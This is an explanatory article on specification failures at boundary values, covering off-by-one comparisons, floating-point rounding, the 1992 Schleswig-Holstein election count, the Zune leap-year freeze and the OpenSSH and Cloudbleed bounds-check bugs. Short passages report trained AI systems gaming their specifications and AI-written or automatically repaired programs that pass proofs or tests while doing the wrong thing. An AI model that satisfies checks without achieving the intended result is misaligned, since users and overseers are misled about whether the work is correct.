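# Boundary Conditions and Specification Failures: How Programs and Trained Systems Follow a Rule and Miss Its Purpose

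## How a correctly running program can do the wrong thing at a threshold

A specification failure occurs when a computer system follows the rule its designers wrote, but that rule differs from the one they meant. This can happen in ordinary programs, where a person writes each rule in code, and in trained AI systems, where a person writes a score for the system to maximise and training produces the behaviour. Many of the simplest cases occur at a threshold, such as a pass mark, an age limit or a speed limit. The program gives different outcomes above and below the threshold, and somebody has to decide what happens to a case exactly at it.

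Suppose an exam is graded in whole marks from 0 to 100, and the examiners want 50 to be a pass. The programmer writes the test `score > 50`, which the computer evaluates correctly for every candidate. Candidates with 51 or more pass and those with 49 or less fail, as intended, but those with exactly 50 also fail. The program is wrong for one of the 101 possible marks, so its error rate across possible marks is just under 1%.

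Candidates' marks are not spread evenly, though. An even spread would put about two out of 200 candidates on exactly 50. If seven of them score 50, the program wrongly fails 3.5% of the candidates. If the exam is so easy that everybody scores above 70, the mistake could stay in the code for years without hurting anyone. The harm depends on how many real cases fall on the boundary and how badly a wrong answer affects each one.

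The harm from a wrong fail can be large. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, found that local scoring of the Regents Examinations, New York's high-school exit exams, led to systematic manipulation of scores just below important cutoffs. Inflating a student's score raised the probability of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the probability of taking advanced coursework by about 10. If the graduation figure applied to the imaginary exam, seven wrong fails would mean about 1.2 fewer graduations. Generous marking of this kind should also put more candidates exactly on the pass mark, the only score for which `score > 50` gives the wrong result.

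### Strict comparison, non-strict comparison and off-by-one errors

The mark of 50 is a boundary value, an input at the exact point where the rule's outcome changes. A strict comparison, "greater than", excludes the boundary value, while a non-strict comparison, "greater than or equal to" (usually typed `>=`), includes it. The examiners' rule is therefore `score >= 50`. Writing `score > 49` would also repair the program if all marks are whole numbers.

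| Mark | `score > 50` | `score >= 50` | `score > 49` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | fail | fail | fail |
| 49.5 | fail | fail | pass |
| 50 | fail | pass | pass |
| 51 | pass | pass | pass |

The two repairs give different results at 49.5. `score > 49` is correct only if marks are whole numbers, an assumption the line of code doesn't state. Suppose the examiners later average the scores of two markers. A candidate with 49 from one and 50 from the other now has 49.5, and the program, though nobody has changed it, passes a candidate who has not reached 50.

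The same mistake can happen when a programmer tests for failing instead of passing. If a score of 50 or more passes, the test for failing is `score < 50`. A programmer who turns "greater than or equal to" into "less than or equal to" writes `score <= 50`, which wrongly fails a score of exactly 50.

When marks are whole numbers, `score > 50` is the same rule as `score >= 51`, so the faulty program sets the pass mark one too high. Programmers call this an off-by-one error, meaning a count, index or limit that is wrong by exactly one. Counting produces these errors as easily as comparing does. There are 101 whole marks from 0 to 100, because both ends are included, so a programmer who reserves 100 places to tally how many candidates got each mark leaves no place for the last mark.

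In *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes*, Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues (2021) searched the 500 most popular Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for changes in which a developer had altered a comparison operator. They found 1,571 candidates and reviewed them by hand until they had confirmed 41 off-by-one mistakes. One came from Gson, a library that converts data to and from a common text format, whose developers had replaced `<` with `<=` in a check on a text's length. The standard static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, detected none of the 41.

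The likely reason is that nothing about `score > 50` looks wrong. It could be the correct rule for another exam, and someone would have to ask the examiners or read their regulations to learn that it is wrong for this one. Sellik and colleagues hoped that a neural network could use the surrounding context to recognise such mistakes. Their best model did well on mistakes they had planted, with 85% precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and 84% recall (the share of mistakes that it found). On the real bugs, those figures dropped to 55% and 46%. At the payment company Adyen, the model flagged 36 methods, and the developers confirmed no bug in any of them. These models date from 2021 and much stronger ones now exist, but any tool that sees only the code still has to guess the intended rule. Testers can check a threshold more directly with boundary value analysis, which tries inputs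 at, just below and just above it.

### Rounding and floating-point arithmetic

A program can have the right operator and threshold and still misclassify a case because the number changed before the comparison. This happened in the state election in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany, on 5 April 1992, as Debora Weber-Wulff (1992) reported two days later in *Rounding error changes Parliament makeup*. A party there generally needs 5% of the vote to win seats. On election night the Greens appeared to have exactly 5%. After midnight, when the results were already public, somebody noticed that they had 4.97%. The program that printed the percentages had rounded the figure up to one decimal place. Election officials had used the software for years.

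In the final count, published in Statistisches Landesamt Schleswig-Holstein's *Landtagswahl in Schleswig-Holstein am 5. April 1992* (1992), the Greens received 74,014 of 1,487,909 valid votes. They were 382 votes short of 5% and got no seats. The Social Democrats got 45 of the 89 seats, a majority of one. (Weber-Wulff's post says the correction gave the Social Democrats a seat from their party list, but the official table lists all 45 as constituency seats.) The statisticians printed every other party's share to one decimal place and the Greens' share to two, and explained in a footnote that the 5% clause required the unrounded number.

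Rounding for display is harmless as long as the program compares first. In the grading program, a mark of 49.6 fails if the program compares before rounding, and passes if it rounds first. Examiners could want either order, but German election law allowed only one.

Floating-point arithmetic, which most computers use for fractions, automatically changes numbers by far smaller amounts because it stores them in binary with a limited number of digits. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* chapter compares the problem to writing one third as a decimal, where each added digit brings 0.333 closer to the exact value but never reaches it. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary either. The nearest value that the usual format of 53 binary digits can hold is 3602879701896397 divided by 2 to the power 55, which is slightly more than 0.1. The stored value of 0.2 is also slightly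 high, while the stored value of 0.3 is slightly low. Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so the test `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false and `0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3` is true.

Suppose a course allows students to miss up to 0.3 of the teaching, and the program correctly uses a non-strict comparison, `missed <= 0.3`. A student who misses 0.1 of the course in autumn and 0.2 in spring is exactly at the limit, but the program computes the sum as 0.30000000000000004 and counts the student as over it. The rounding error can also go the other way. If a program adds up ten tasks worth 0.1 each, one at a time, the total is slightly less than 1, and a student who has completed everything fails the test `total >= 1.0`. Because the error can go in either direction, choosing between strict and non-strict comparisons does not fix the problem.

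Rounding each 0.1 before adding does not help, because each is already the closest number the machine can store. The Python documentation describes a decimal module for uses such as accounting and a function, `isclose`, that treats two numbers as equal if their difference is small enough. Someone then has to choose how small, which creates another threshold. For exam marks, the simplest solution is to store whole numbers, counting in tenths of a mark if necessary.

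### Intended rule, written rule and behaviour

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a vocabulary for these gaps that separates an AI system's ideal, design and revealed specifications. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

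In plainer words, these are the intended rule, the written rule and the behaviour. For the grading program, the intended rule is that 50 or more passes, the written rule is `score > 50`, and the behaviour is that seven people who scored 50 fail. The same distinction applies outside computing. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want their staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session. The employees attend but mostly ignore it.

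A hand-written program's behaviour follows from its code unless the hardware or underlying software malfunctions. A reader can in principle predict that behaviour by reading the code as the programming language defines it. The attendance program that rejects 0.1 + 0.2 follows its written rule exactly. The result surprises readers who assume school arithmetic, because the machine uses binary fractions.

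A written rule determines a trained system's behaviour less directly than it determines an ordinary program's. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) count the training environment, the reward function and the learning algorithm as part of the specification. The behaviour that these produce together is hard to predict. A trained system may satisfy the written objective without achieving the intended outcome, which DeepMind (2020) calls specification gaming, or it may learn something that the objective did not describe.

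### Three kinds of fault

Three different mistakes can put the same line, `score > 50`, into the grading program.

A grading program can run without error and still treat a mark of exactly 50 in a way the examiners never chose. One possible cause is a coding slip, where the regulations say that a mark of 50 or more passes but the programmer types the wrong operator. Another is a wrong specification. The examiners wanted 50 to pass, but the regulations were carelessly written to require "more than 50 marks", and the programmer implements them faithfully. The last is an undecided case. The regulations call 50 "the borderline", and nobody on the board ever asked whether it passes. Any comparison operator the programmer picks will either pass or fail a mark of 50, so the programmer ends up making examination policy, possibly without noticing.

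The code is identical in all three situations, so reading it more closely won't show which one occurred. An investigator has to find the regulations and, if they match the code, ask the examiners what they meant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, likewise says investigators should trace an observed AI failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction between them before blaming the objective.

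Engineers similarly divide checking into verification and validation. Verification compares the program with its specification, and would catch the coding slip. Validation checks whether the specification meets the need, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) phrases as "did I build the right system?" Only validation can catch a wrong specification. Both can miss an undecided case, because the examiners may review the regulations, find nothing they disagree with, and approve them.

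In the narrow sense, a specification failure requires a faulty specification, such as exam regulations under which a candidate needs more than 50 marks to pass when the examiners wanted 50 to be enough. A specification that leaves a case undecided can also fail in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an omission alone does not make a specification defective, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. Regulations that don't mention half marks do no harm in an exam that awards none. They fail when a candidate scores 49.5 and the program produces an outcome that the examiners reject when asked. Even then, the classification is somewhat uncertain, because the examiners settled on the intended rule only afterwards, and two examiners may disagree about it.

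A coding slip is not a specification failure in the narrow sense, because the specification is right and the program departs from it. The 1992 election is an example, since the law set the limit at 5% and the software in effect applied a lower one.

The coding slip is still worth studying together with the other two. The computer executes only the code, so once the program is running, a wrong operator in the code and a wrong phrase in the regulations have the same effect on the same seven candidates. Many programs also have no separate specification, so the code is the only place where anyone wrote the rule down. This is usually true in machine learning as well, where a reward function is both the statement of what the designers want and the code that computes the score. Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer "actually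 implements", and under that definition a wrong operator in a reward function is as much a misspecification as a badly chosen goal.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Proving mathematically that a program is correct may not remove such faults. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof of correctness establishes less than its name suggests. Speaking to physicians at a meeting on the prevention of nuclear war, he began with an account of a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe it, because the system was new and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals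 back to earth.

In Smith's account, a proof of correctness involves two formal descriptions. The specification describes what the result must be, and the program sets out the steps for producing it. The proof shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. In practice both descriptions are long and intricate, and people make mistakes in both. Smith thought it "between misleading and immoral" to call their agreement correctness, and proposed the term "relative consistency" instead.

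His example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, and it will return 1 and the number itself for every input. Whoever wrote the specification wanted both factors to differ from 1 but forgot to require it. With that condition added, a program may return −1 and −14, which also meets the specification but isn't what anyone wanted. If both factors must be greater than 1, a prime number such as 13 has no answer, and somebody must decide what the program should do with it.

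The same thing happens when we try to prove the grading program correct. If the specification requires a pass for marks above 50, `score > 50` is easy to prove correct. If it requires a pass for marks of 50 or more, the proof fails at 50. The failure exposes the mismatch but doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong. Smith made the general point that when a program and its specification disagree, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program.

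Smith's deeper objection is that a program and its specification both rely on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal content have trouble detecting bicycles, which contain too little iron. The Thule designers' model of the sky did not include radar echoes from the moon. If they had written a formal specification and proved the program correct, both would have used that model, and Smith saw no reason to think the designers would have considered the moon. Similarly, the rules `score > 49` and `score >= 50` are provably equivalent if marks are whole numbers, but the proof doesn't cover a mark of 49.5, which satisfies only the first rule.

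Smith also doubted that "the intended rule" always belongs to a single person or group. He imagined a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician told to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. A program that does what the technician intended may not do what the people wanted. The grading program has a shorter chain, from the examiners through whoever drafted the regulations to the programmer, which a wrong specification or an undecided case can break.

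He still thought proofs had value. Trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model, and they find many simple bugs on the way. He called a proof added insurance that cannot replace experience with the program in its real setting.

The techniques have advanced greatly since 1985, when they could handle programs of a few hundred lines, and language models now write programs, specifications and proofs together. The limit that Smith described remains. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, took AI-written programs that had passed an automatic proof checker and ran them on tests that the models had not seen. On two sets of programming tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of these programs failed. The researchers treat these figures as a rough proxy, since a failure may also come from a fault in the tools or the test. In one of their examples, a program should return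 the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and its proof is valid because 0 meets the specification.

A person who reviews the specification may catch that error. An error is harder to catch when the specification repeats the program's mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. In most cases where something went wrong, the proof failed, which at least signals a problem. In a smaller number, the checker accepted the faulty program. This happened more often because the program's behaviour had misled the model than because the model had written a specification that was merely too loose. In the exam example, such a model would read "50 passes" in the regulations, see `score > 50`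 in the code, and write a specification that requires more than 50 marks to pass.

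## The Zune music player that froze on the last day of 2008

Unlike the faulty grading program, which gives every candidate a result, a program that compares one number with two different thresholds can get stuck between them and give no result. This happened to the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, on 31 December 2008. The fault disabled an estimated 1 million players, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009), and people who had spent hours on playlists for New Year's Eve parties had to find something else. ABC News' *ZuneGate '08* described players that reset or switched off without warning, then hung on the loading screen when their owners turned them back on. In *Zune in the zone* (2009), Michael Kaplan, a Microsoft engineer, reported that his own player froze while charging and he could not turn it off.

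The same day, Microsoft traced the fault to the clock driver, the software that reads the hardware clock for the rest of the system. The driver mishandled the last day of a leap year, according to Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008).

### Tracing the loop

The Zune's clock stored the date as a number of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. The driver had to convert this number into a year and a day within that year. Make's *Cause of ZUNE leapyear problem* (2008) published the part of the code that does so. With the arithmetic written out and notes added after the double slashes, it reads:

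```
year = 1980;
while (days > 365) {           // outer test
    if (IsLeapYear(year)) {
        if (days > 366) {      // inner test
            days = days - 366;
            year = year + 1;
        }                      // if the inner test is false, do nothing
    } else {                   // ordinary year
        days = days - 365;
        year = year + 1;
    }
}
```

The `while` loop checks its condition before each pass and repeats the code in its outer braces as long as the condition holds. Each pass should subtract one year from `days` (366 days for a leap year, 365 otherwise) and add one to `year`. When the loop ends, `days` should hold the day of the current year. The driver then converts that into a month and a day of the month, as BGR explained.

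From 1980 to 2008 there are 29 years, counting both ends, and eight of them are leap years. The last day of 2008 is therefore day 29 × 365 + 8 = 10,593. Starting from that number, the loop runs like this:

| Pass | `year` | `days` | `days > 365` | Leap year? | `days > 366` | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1980 | 10,593 | true | yes | true | 1981, 10,227 |
| 2 | 1981 | 10,227 | true | no | not reached | 1982, 9,862 |
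| … | | | | | | |
| 28 | 2007 | 731 | true | no | not reached | 2008, 366 |
| 29 | 2008 | 366 | true | yes | false | 2008, 366 |
| 30 | 2008 | 366 | true | yes | false | 2008, 366 |

After 28 passes the loop has reached the right date, the 366th day of 2008, but it doesn't stop. The outer test is true because 366 is more than 365, so the loop continues. The inner test is false because 366 is not more than 366, so nothing changes and every later pass is identical. Programmers call this an infinite loop, or non-termination.

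Each test is reasonable alone. The outer test, which continues the loop while more than 365 days remain, is correct for an ordinary year. The inner test, which lets the program subtract a leap year only if more than 366 days remain, is correct for a leap year. They conflict only when exactly 366 days remain in a leap year. The outer test then keeps the loop going, but the inner test prevents the program from subtracting any days.

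The code works on the dates on either side. On 30 December 2008, the loop reaches 2008 with 365 days left and stops. On 1 January 2009, it reaches 2008 with 367 days left, subtracts 366, and stops at day 1 of 2009. The freeze occurs only on the last day of a leap year, which is usually one day in 1,461. The affected model dated from 2006, so 31 December 2008 was the first such day since its release.

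The day count is easy to get wrong. *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a well-known explanation of the bug from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, counts 1 January 1980 as day 1 but gives 31 December 2008 as day 10,592. That number is the result of subtracting one date from the other, which leaves out the starting day. Under the post's own convention, day 10,592 is 30 December, and the loop would have stopped normally. After a reader pointed out a different slip, a "less than" that should have been "greater than", the author corrected it, but the off-by-one error in the day count remains. The explanation of the loop is otherwise right.

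### Why waiting a day worked

Microsoft's remedy was to unplug the player, let the battery run down, and wait until after noon Greenwich time on 1 January to restart it, according to ABC News' *Microsoft's Official Fix for Failing Zunes*. By then the new year had begun in every time zone.

A frozen player had to be restarted after midnight before it would work again. The driver passes the day number to the conversion function as a copy, so the loop would have kept using 10,593 even after the hardware clock changed. Restarting made the driver read the clock again, and by then the day number was 10,594.

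The Zune's software first reads the clock near the end of start-up, so a player switched on that day could not finish starting. A player that was already running might keep working. In *Back to Basics*, Scott Hanselman described a video shop manager who had played music on a 30 GB Zune all day. Hanselman guessed that the manager had not restarted it or that its clock was wrong.

The workaround left the code as it was. Microsoft said it would issue a proper fix before the next leap year, 2012.

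### Repairs that fail and repairs that work

An obvious repair is to change the inner test from `days > 366` to `days >= 366`. On 31 December 2008, the loop still reaches 2008 with 366 days left, but the inner test is now true, so the program subtracts 366 days and adds a year. The player no longer freezes in this loop, but the loop ends with `year` at 2009, which is wrong, and `days` at 0. The driver must then convert day 0 of 2009, which does not exist, into a month and date.

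A Make reader proposed deleting the inner test, which has the same effect because the outer test already guarantees that at least 366 days remain. Another reader pointed out that on the last day of 2012 it would still be 2012, so the program must not subtract that year's days.

A third suggestion under the same article was to put the whole decision into the outer test:

```
while (days > 366 || (IsLeapYear(year) && days == 366))
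```

The symbol `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". The reader explained correctly that a remainder of 366 should lead to another pass only in an ordinary year, but left out the "not" before `IsLeapYear`. With the original loop body, this version still freezes on 31 December 2008. It also has a new bug, because it stops too early on 1 January 2008 and reports that date as the 366th day of 2007.

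A commenter on Slashdot's *Microsoft Issues Workaround For Zune Freeze* gave a version that works:

```
while (days > daysInYear(year))
{
    days -= daysInYear(year);
    year += 1;
}
```

Here `daysInYear` returns 366 for a leap year and 365 for any other. If more days remain than the current year contains, the loop subtracts the length of that year and continues. On 31 December 2008, it reaches 2008 with 366 days left and stops with the right answer, because 366 is not greater than 366. The loop always stops because every pass reduces `days` by at least 365. The original loop also works if the programmer adds an `else break`, which exits the loop when the inner test is false. *Leap year and the Zune*, a programmer's analysis of the bug, recommends against this because it makes the code harder to follow.

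How good a repair looks also depends on which output somebody checks. GenProg, an automatic repair program, copies, deletes and moves pieces of a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Its developers tried it on a version of the Zune loop that only printed the year. Its patch printed 2008 for day 10,593 and passed every test, but left `days` at 0. The real driver also needs the day, so the date would have been day 0 of 2008. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on GenProg, explains that tests specify only part of what people want, so a program can always be written that passes the tests but fails the other requirements.

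### Where the code came from

Microsoft probably didn't write the loop. The person who found it took the source code from the website of Freescale Semiconductor, which made the clock hardware. A reader of Make noticed two copyright notices in the file and guessed that Microsoft had modified Freescale's original. Hanselman, who worked for Microsoft but not on the Zune, called the explanation plausible but said he could not vouch for it. The evidence is still strong, because Microsoft blamed the clock driver and the last day of a leap year, and the published loop fails on that day.

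The origin would also explain why other Zunes kept working. Only the 30 GB model contained the part that this driver controlled, according to the Microsoft statement that Kaplan reproduced. Microsoft and Toshiba had based that model on Toshiba's Gigabeat S, which also froze, according to forum reports relayed by Slashdot.

The Zune team apparently reused existing code that already contained the bug. Several commenters thought the programmers should have used an existing, well-tested date routine, and *Leap year and the Zune* makes the same complaint and points to published solutions. Reusing a routine helps only if somebody has tested it on dates such as the last day of a leap year.

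In a comment under Princeton CITP's post, Carl Witty reported that Max Hailperin had found a second, almost identical routine in the same source file that did the same job without the bug. If so, this was a coding slip rather than a wrong specification, because nobody disputes what date follows 30 December 2008, and somebody working on that file had already written the conversion correctly.

### Could automatic analysis have caught it?

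The Princeton post concluded that software errors would remain "a fact of life" for the foreseeable future, because an error-free large program was too much to hope for. Pedro Vasconcelos, a reader, thought this too pessimistic for such a simple mistake. A static analysis tool can examine the possible paths through a loop, and here it would find one on which neither `days` nor `year` changes. The program takes that path only in a leap year with `days > 365` and `days <= 366`. Only 366 meets both conditions, so the tool would report the value that causes the freeze along with the warning.

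*Frozen Zunes* (2008), a blog post from the day of the failure, also suggested that such a tool could detect the bug. GrammaTech later reported that its commercial tool, CodeSonar, finds the loop, though the company was advertising the tool and already knew where the bug was.

People also disagreed about how much blame the programmers deserved. Kaplan wrote that it was "a mistake that should have been found", particularly since Microsoft had reviewed its time-handling code after daylight saving problems in 2007. *Leap year and the Zune* was harsher, because a test on the last day of any leap year would have exposed the bug. In Thoughts on QA's *The three REAL software testing/software quality lessons learned from the Zune incident* (2009), a software tester called it unprofessional to say that everyone should have caught it. Hanselman warned that running every line of a program does not show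 that every line ran correctly, and a single test on 1 January 2009 would have missed the bug because it runs every line of this loop and still gives the right date.

No tool can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but a tool can find many infinite loops if its users accept that it will miss others. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, describe one called Pulse∞. It follows a loop for a few passes, three by default, and keeps track of the conditions that decide which way the program goes. If a pass brings the program back to the same conditions, it can repeat that pass forever. One of their small examples closely resembles the Zune loop:

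```
while (y < 100) { if (y < 50) x++; else y++; }
```

If `y` starts below 50, the program keeps adding one to `x`, and `y` never gets closer to 100. Three passes should also be enough for the Zune loop, even though the real failure came on the 29th pass. Day 366 is the last day of 1980, a leap year, so the first pass changes nothing when the input is 366.

The researchers ran Pulse∞ on more than 100 million lines of code. It analyzed the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in just over ten minutes. They found more than 30 previously unknown faults, along with 203 false alarms. That is a manageable number of reports to check for so much code, and it supports Vasconcelos on this type of bug.

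Another 36 alerts were for loops that can run forever by design, such as one that waits for the next event. The tool can't tell these from mistakes, so a person still has to know what the loop is for, as with `score > 50`. The Zune loop is easier to judge, since anyone can assume that a date conversion should finish.

The same assumption does not help detect the bad repair. With `days >= 366` the loop always stops, so a tool that looks only for infinite loops would accept it, even though it can produce a day 0. To reject it, a tool needs some statement of the correct date. If Witty's report is accurate, the second routine in the driver file could have supplied one. There are only 36,525 dates from 1980 to 2079, so a programmer could run both routines on every one and look for any date on which they disagree or one fails to finish.

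## Two faulty bounds checks: OpenSSH in 2002 and Cloudflare in 2017

The Zune reached its boundary value on a fixed date, and its owners noticed at once. A faulty comparison that protects a program's memory can go unnoticed for much longer, because ordinary use may never produce the boundary value and the program may keep running when it does. This happened in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and at the internet company Cloudflare.

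Programs usually number the entries of a table from 0, so a table of 10 entries has entries 0 to 9. Before using an entry number that came from outside the program, a program should check that the number is in range. Programmers call this a bounds check. For a table of n entries, the check has to accept 0 to n − 1 and reject everything else, including n.

The C language, which both OpenSSH and Cloudflare's software used, doesn't make this check automatically. If a C program tries to read entry 10 of a table whose 10 entries are numbered 0 to 9, the computer typically fetches whatever lies in memory just after the table and treats it as an entry. MITRE's *CWE-193*, the page on off-by-one errors in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of a loop that fills a table of 60 characters but continues while `i <= 60` instead of `i < 60`, so it also writes to a 61st place. Such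 errors can crash a program, corrupt data or let an attacker run their own commands.

### The OpenSSH channel check

An OpenSSH connection can carry several streams of data, called channels, and the program looks up each channel by its number in a table. In the code, `id` is the number requested and `channels_alloc` is the size of the table. Until March 2002, the program rejected a number if this test was true:

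```
id < 0 || id > channels_alloc
```

Friedl (2002), in *OpenSSH Security Advisory (adv.channelalloc)*, published the patch, which adds one character:

```
id < 0 || id >= channels_alloc
```

The line had already been wrong in another way. Nagy (2002), writing on the Bugtraq security mailing list, traced it back to March 2000, when it had "and" (`&&`) in place of "or" (`||`). No number is both below zero and above the size of the table, so that version rejected nothing. In June 2000 a developer changed "and" to "or" but left the `>` as it was, and it stayed for another 20 months. With a table of 10 entries, the three versions behave like this:

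| `id` | From March 2000 | From June 2000 | From March 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 0 to 9 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 11 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Somebody had therefore found a logical mistake in this very line, corrected it, and missed the other one.

The flaw affected versions 2.0 to 3.0.2. Anyone with an account on a vulnerable server could exploit it, and a malicious server could attack a vulnerable program that connected to it. According to CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSH contains a one-off overflow of an array* (2002), the server program usually ran as root, an account with unrestricted control, so an ordinary user could take over the computer. The affected systems included Mac OS X, OpenBSD and several versions of Linux. Joost Pol, who discovered the flaw, thought an attack without an account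 might also be possible, though nobody had shown one. Pol (2002), *OpenSSH off-by-one*, describes the technical problem in full as "Simple off by one error. Patch included." Pol told the developers on 4 March, and they corrected the line the same day.

This was a coding error that could be recognized without knowing the designers' intent, because the table's size determines which entries exist. A check of the same form can be harder to judge. Gogs, a program for hosting code on one's own server, rejected an access level if `mode > AccessModeOwner`, where the owner's level is 4. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In gogs.io/gogs* explains that this let a repository administrator gain the owner's powers, and that the check should have used `>=`. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.3, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-52804* (2026).

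Level 4 does exist, though. A comment above the Gogs check reads "Discard invalid input", and `>` correctly tests whether a level exists. The check is wrong only because the function should not let anyone grant the owner's level. A reviewer who knew the list of levels but not the rule about who may grant them could easily have approved it.

### Cloudflare's test for the end of a page

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies' sites. In 2017 it handled roughly a tenth of the world's internet traffic (Hackett, 2017, *Google's Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone*). It changes some pages before delivering them, for instance to hide email addresses from programs that collect them. To make these changes, it uses a parser that reads the page character by character from a buffer, a block of memory that holds some or all of the text. Cloudflare's engineers wrote their parser in Ragel, a tool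 that turns descriptions of text patterns into C code.

The generated code uses two pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The pointer `p` marks the character that the parser is reading, and `pe` marks the place just after the last character. To move forward, the parser runs this test:

```
if ( ++p == pe )
    goto _test_eof;
```

The `++` adds one to `p` before the comparison. If `p` then equals `pe`, the parser jumps to the code that handles the end of the buffer.

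In *Incident report on memory leak caused by Cloudflare parser bug*, John Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, traced the failure on a page that ended in the unfinished tag `<script type="`. Counting from 0, the tag's 14 characters occupy positions 0 to 13, so `pe` is at position 14. The parser should have stopped when `p` moved from 13 to 14. Instead, the unfinished tag triggered an error handler that Cloudflare's engineers had written, which sent the parser back to look for the next part of the tag while `p` was already at 14. The code then added one to `p` and compared 15 with 14. Because the two were unequal, the parser kept reading, and `p` kept increasing, so it could not equal 14 again.

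The handler should first have moved `p` back by one with Ragel's `fhold` command. The handler for well-formed tags, in the same few lines of code, included that command.

| Version | `p` before the test | `p` after adding one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 14 | 15 | 15 = 14 is false, so it reads on |
| With `fhold` | 13 | 14 | 14 = 14 is true, so it stops |
| With `>=` instead of `==` | 14 | 15 | 15 ≥ 14 is true, so it stops |

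### Why the flaw lay dormant for years

An error handler of this kind can run when the parser reaches a character it can't use or when the text runs out. If `fhold` is missing, an error in the middle of a page only makes the parser resume at the next character, but an error at the end of the page makes it read past the end of the buffer. For years the handler never ran at the end of a page, so the missing command didn't cause an overrun.

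The reason was the way the parser received its text. A page can arrive in several buffers, each with a flag, `last_buf`, that is 1 for the final buffer and 0 for the others. The last buffer with text used to arrive with the flag at 0, followed by an empty buffer with the flag at 1. Cloudflare's program didn't call the parser for empty buffers. So when a page ended in an unfinished tag, the parser treated the rest of the tag as still to come and didn't run the error handler.

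Then Cloudflare began replacing the old parser with a new one, cf-html. When both parsers processed the same page, the last buffer of text reached the old parser with the flag at 1. The handler now ran at the end of the text, and the parser started reading other people's data.

The new parser had no such fault. Its engineers had spent hours checking it for security problems, but the flaw was in the old code it was replacing. Someone checking either parser alone could easily have missed the problem, because `last_buf` appears in neither the test `++p == pe` nor the error handler. The grading rule `score > 49` is fragile in the same way, since it works only while examiners award whole marks.

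### How much leaked

Cloudflare introduced the new parser gradually. Its *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) estimates that fewer than 180 sites could trigger the bug from 22 September 2016 to 13 February 2017, and that they triggered it 605,037 times. On 13 February, Cloudflare moved part of its email-hiding feature to the new parser. The number of sites rose to 6,457, and they triggered the bug another 637,034 times before the company stopped the leak on 18 February. The average rose from about 4,200 leaks a day to more than 125,000.

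Graham-Cumming reported that, at the peak, about 1 in every 3,300,000 requests through Cloudflare may have leaked memory. Together with the 637,034 leaks, that rate implies about two trillion requests in five days. The bug leaked memory only when a page ended in a broken tag, its last buffer was short, and the site used certain features. Only about 0.06% of websites had pages that ended in such a tag.

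The leak could expose data from people who had never visited a faulty page, because the parser copied whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could belong to any other Cloudflare customer. Search engines stored some of the leaked data. It included cookies, which can let someone impersonate a logged-in user, and a private key that Cloudflare used to encrypt connections between its own machines. Customers' own encryption keys were in a separate process and did not leak.

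Accounts differ on how sensitive the leaked data was. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, discovered the leak when he noticed odd fragments of memory during routine testing. His report, quoted in the blog post *Cloudbleed*, lists private messages from dating sites, hotel bookings and passwords. Cloudflare later examined thousands of pages cached by search engines and found an average of 0.44 cookies per leak but no passwords or credit card numbers.

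Both accounts can be true. If a random sample of 3,000 leaks contained no passwords, the real rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or more than 1,200 leaks out of 1.24 million. Cloudflare warned against concluding from the sample that no passwords had leaked. Its figures are better evidence that leaked passwords were rare than that there were none.

### Whether `>=` would have prevented it

Graham-Cumming wrote that `>=` would have caught the overrun, but also that the bug was "not the fault of Ragel". The two statements are compatible, because an equality test is correct as long as the pointer cannot step past the end.

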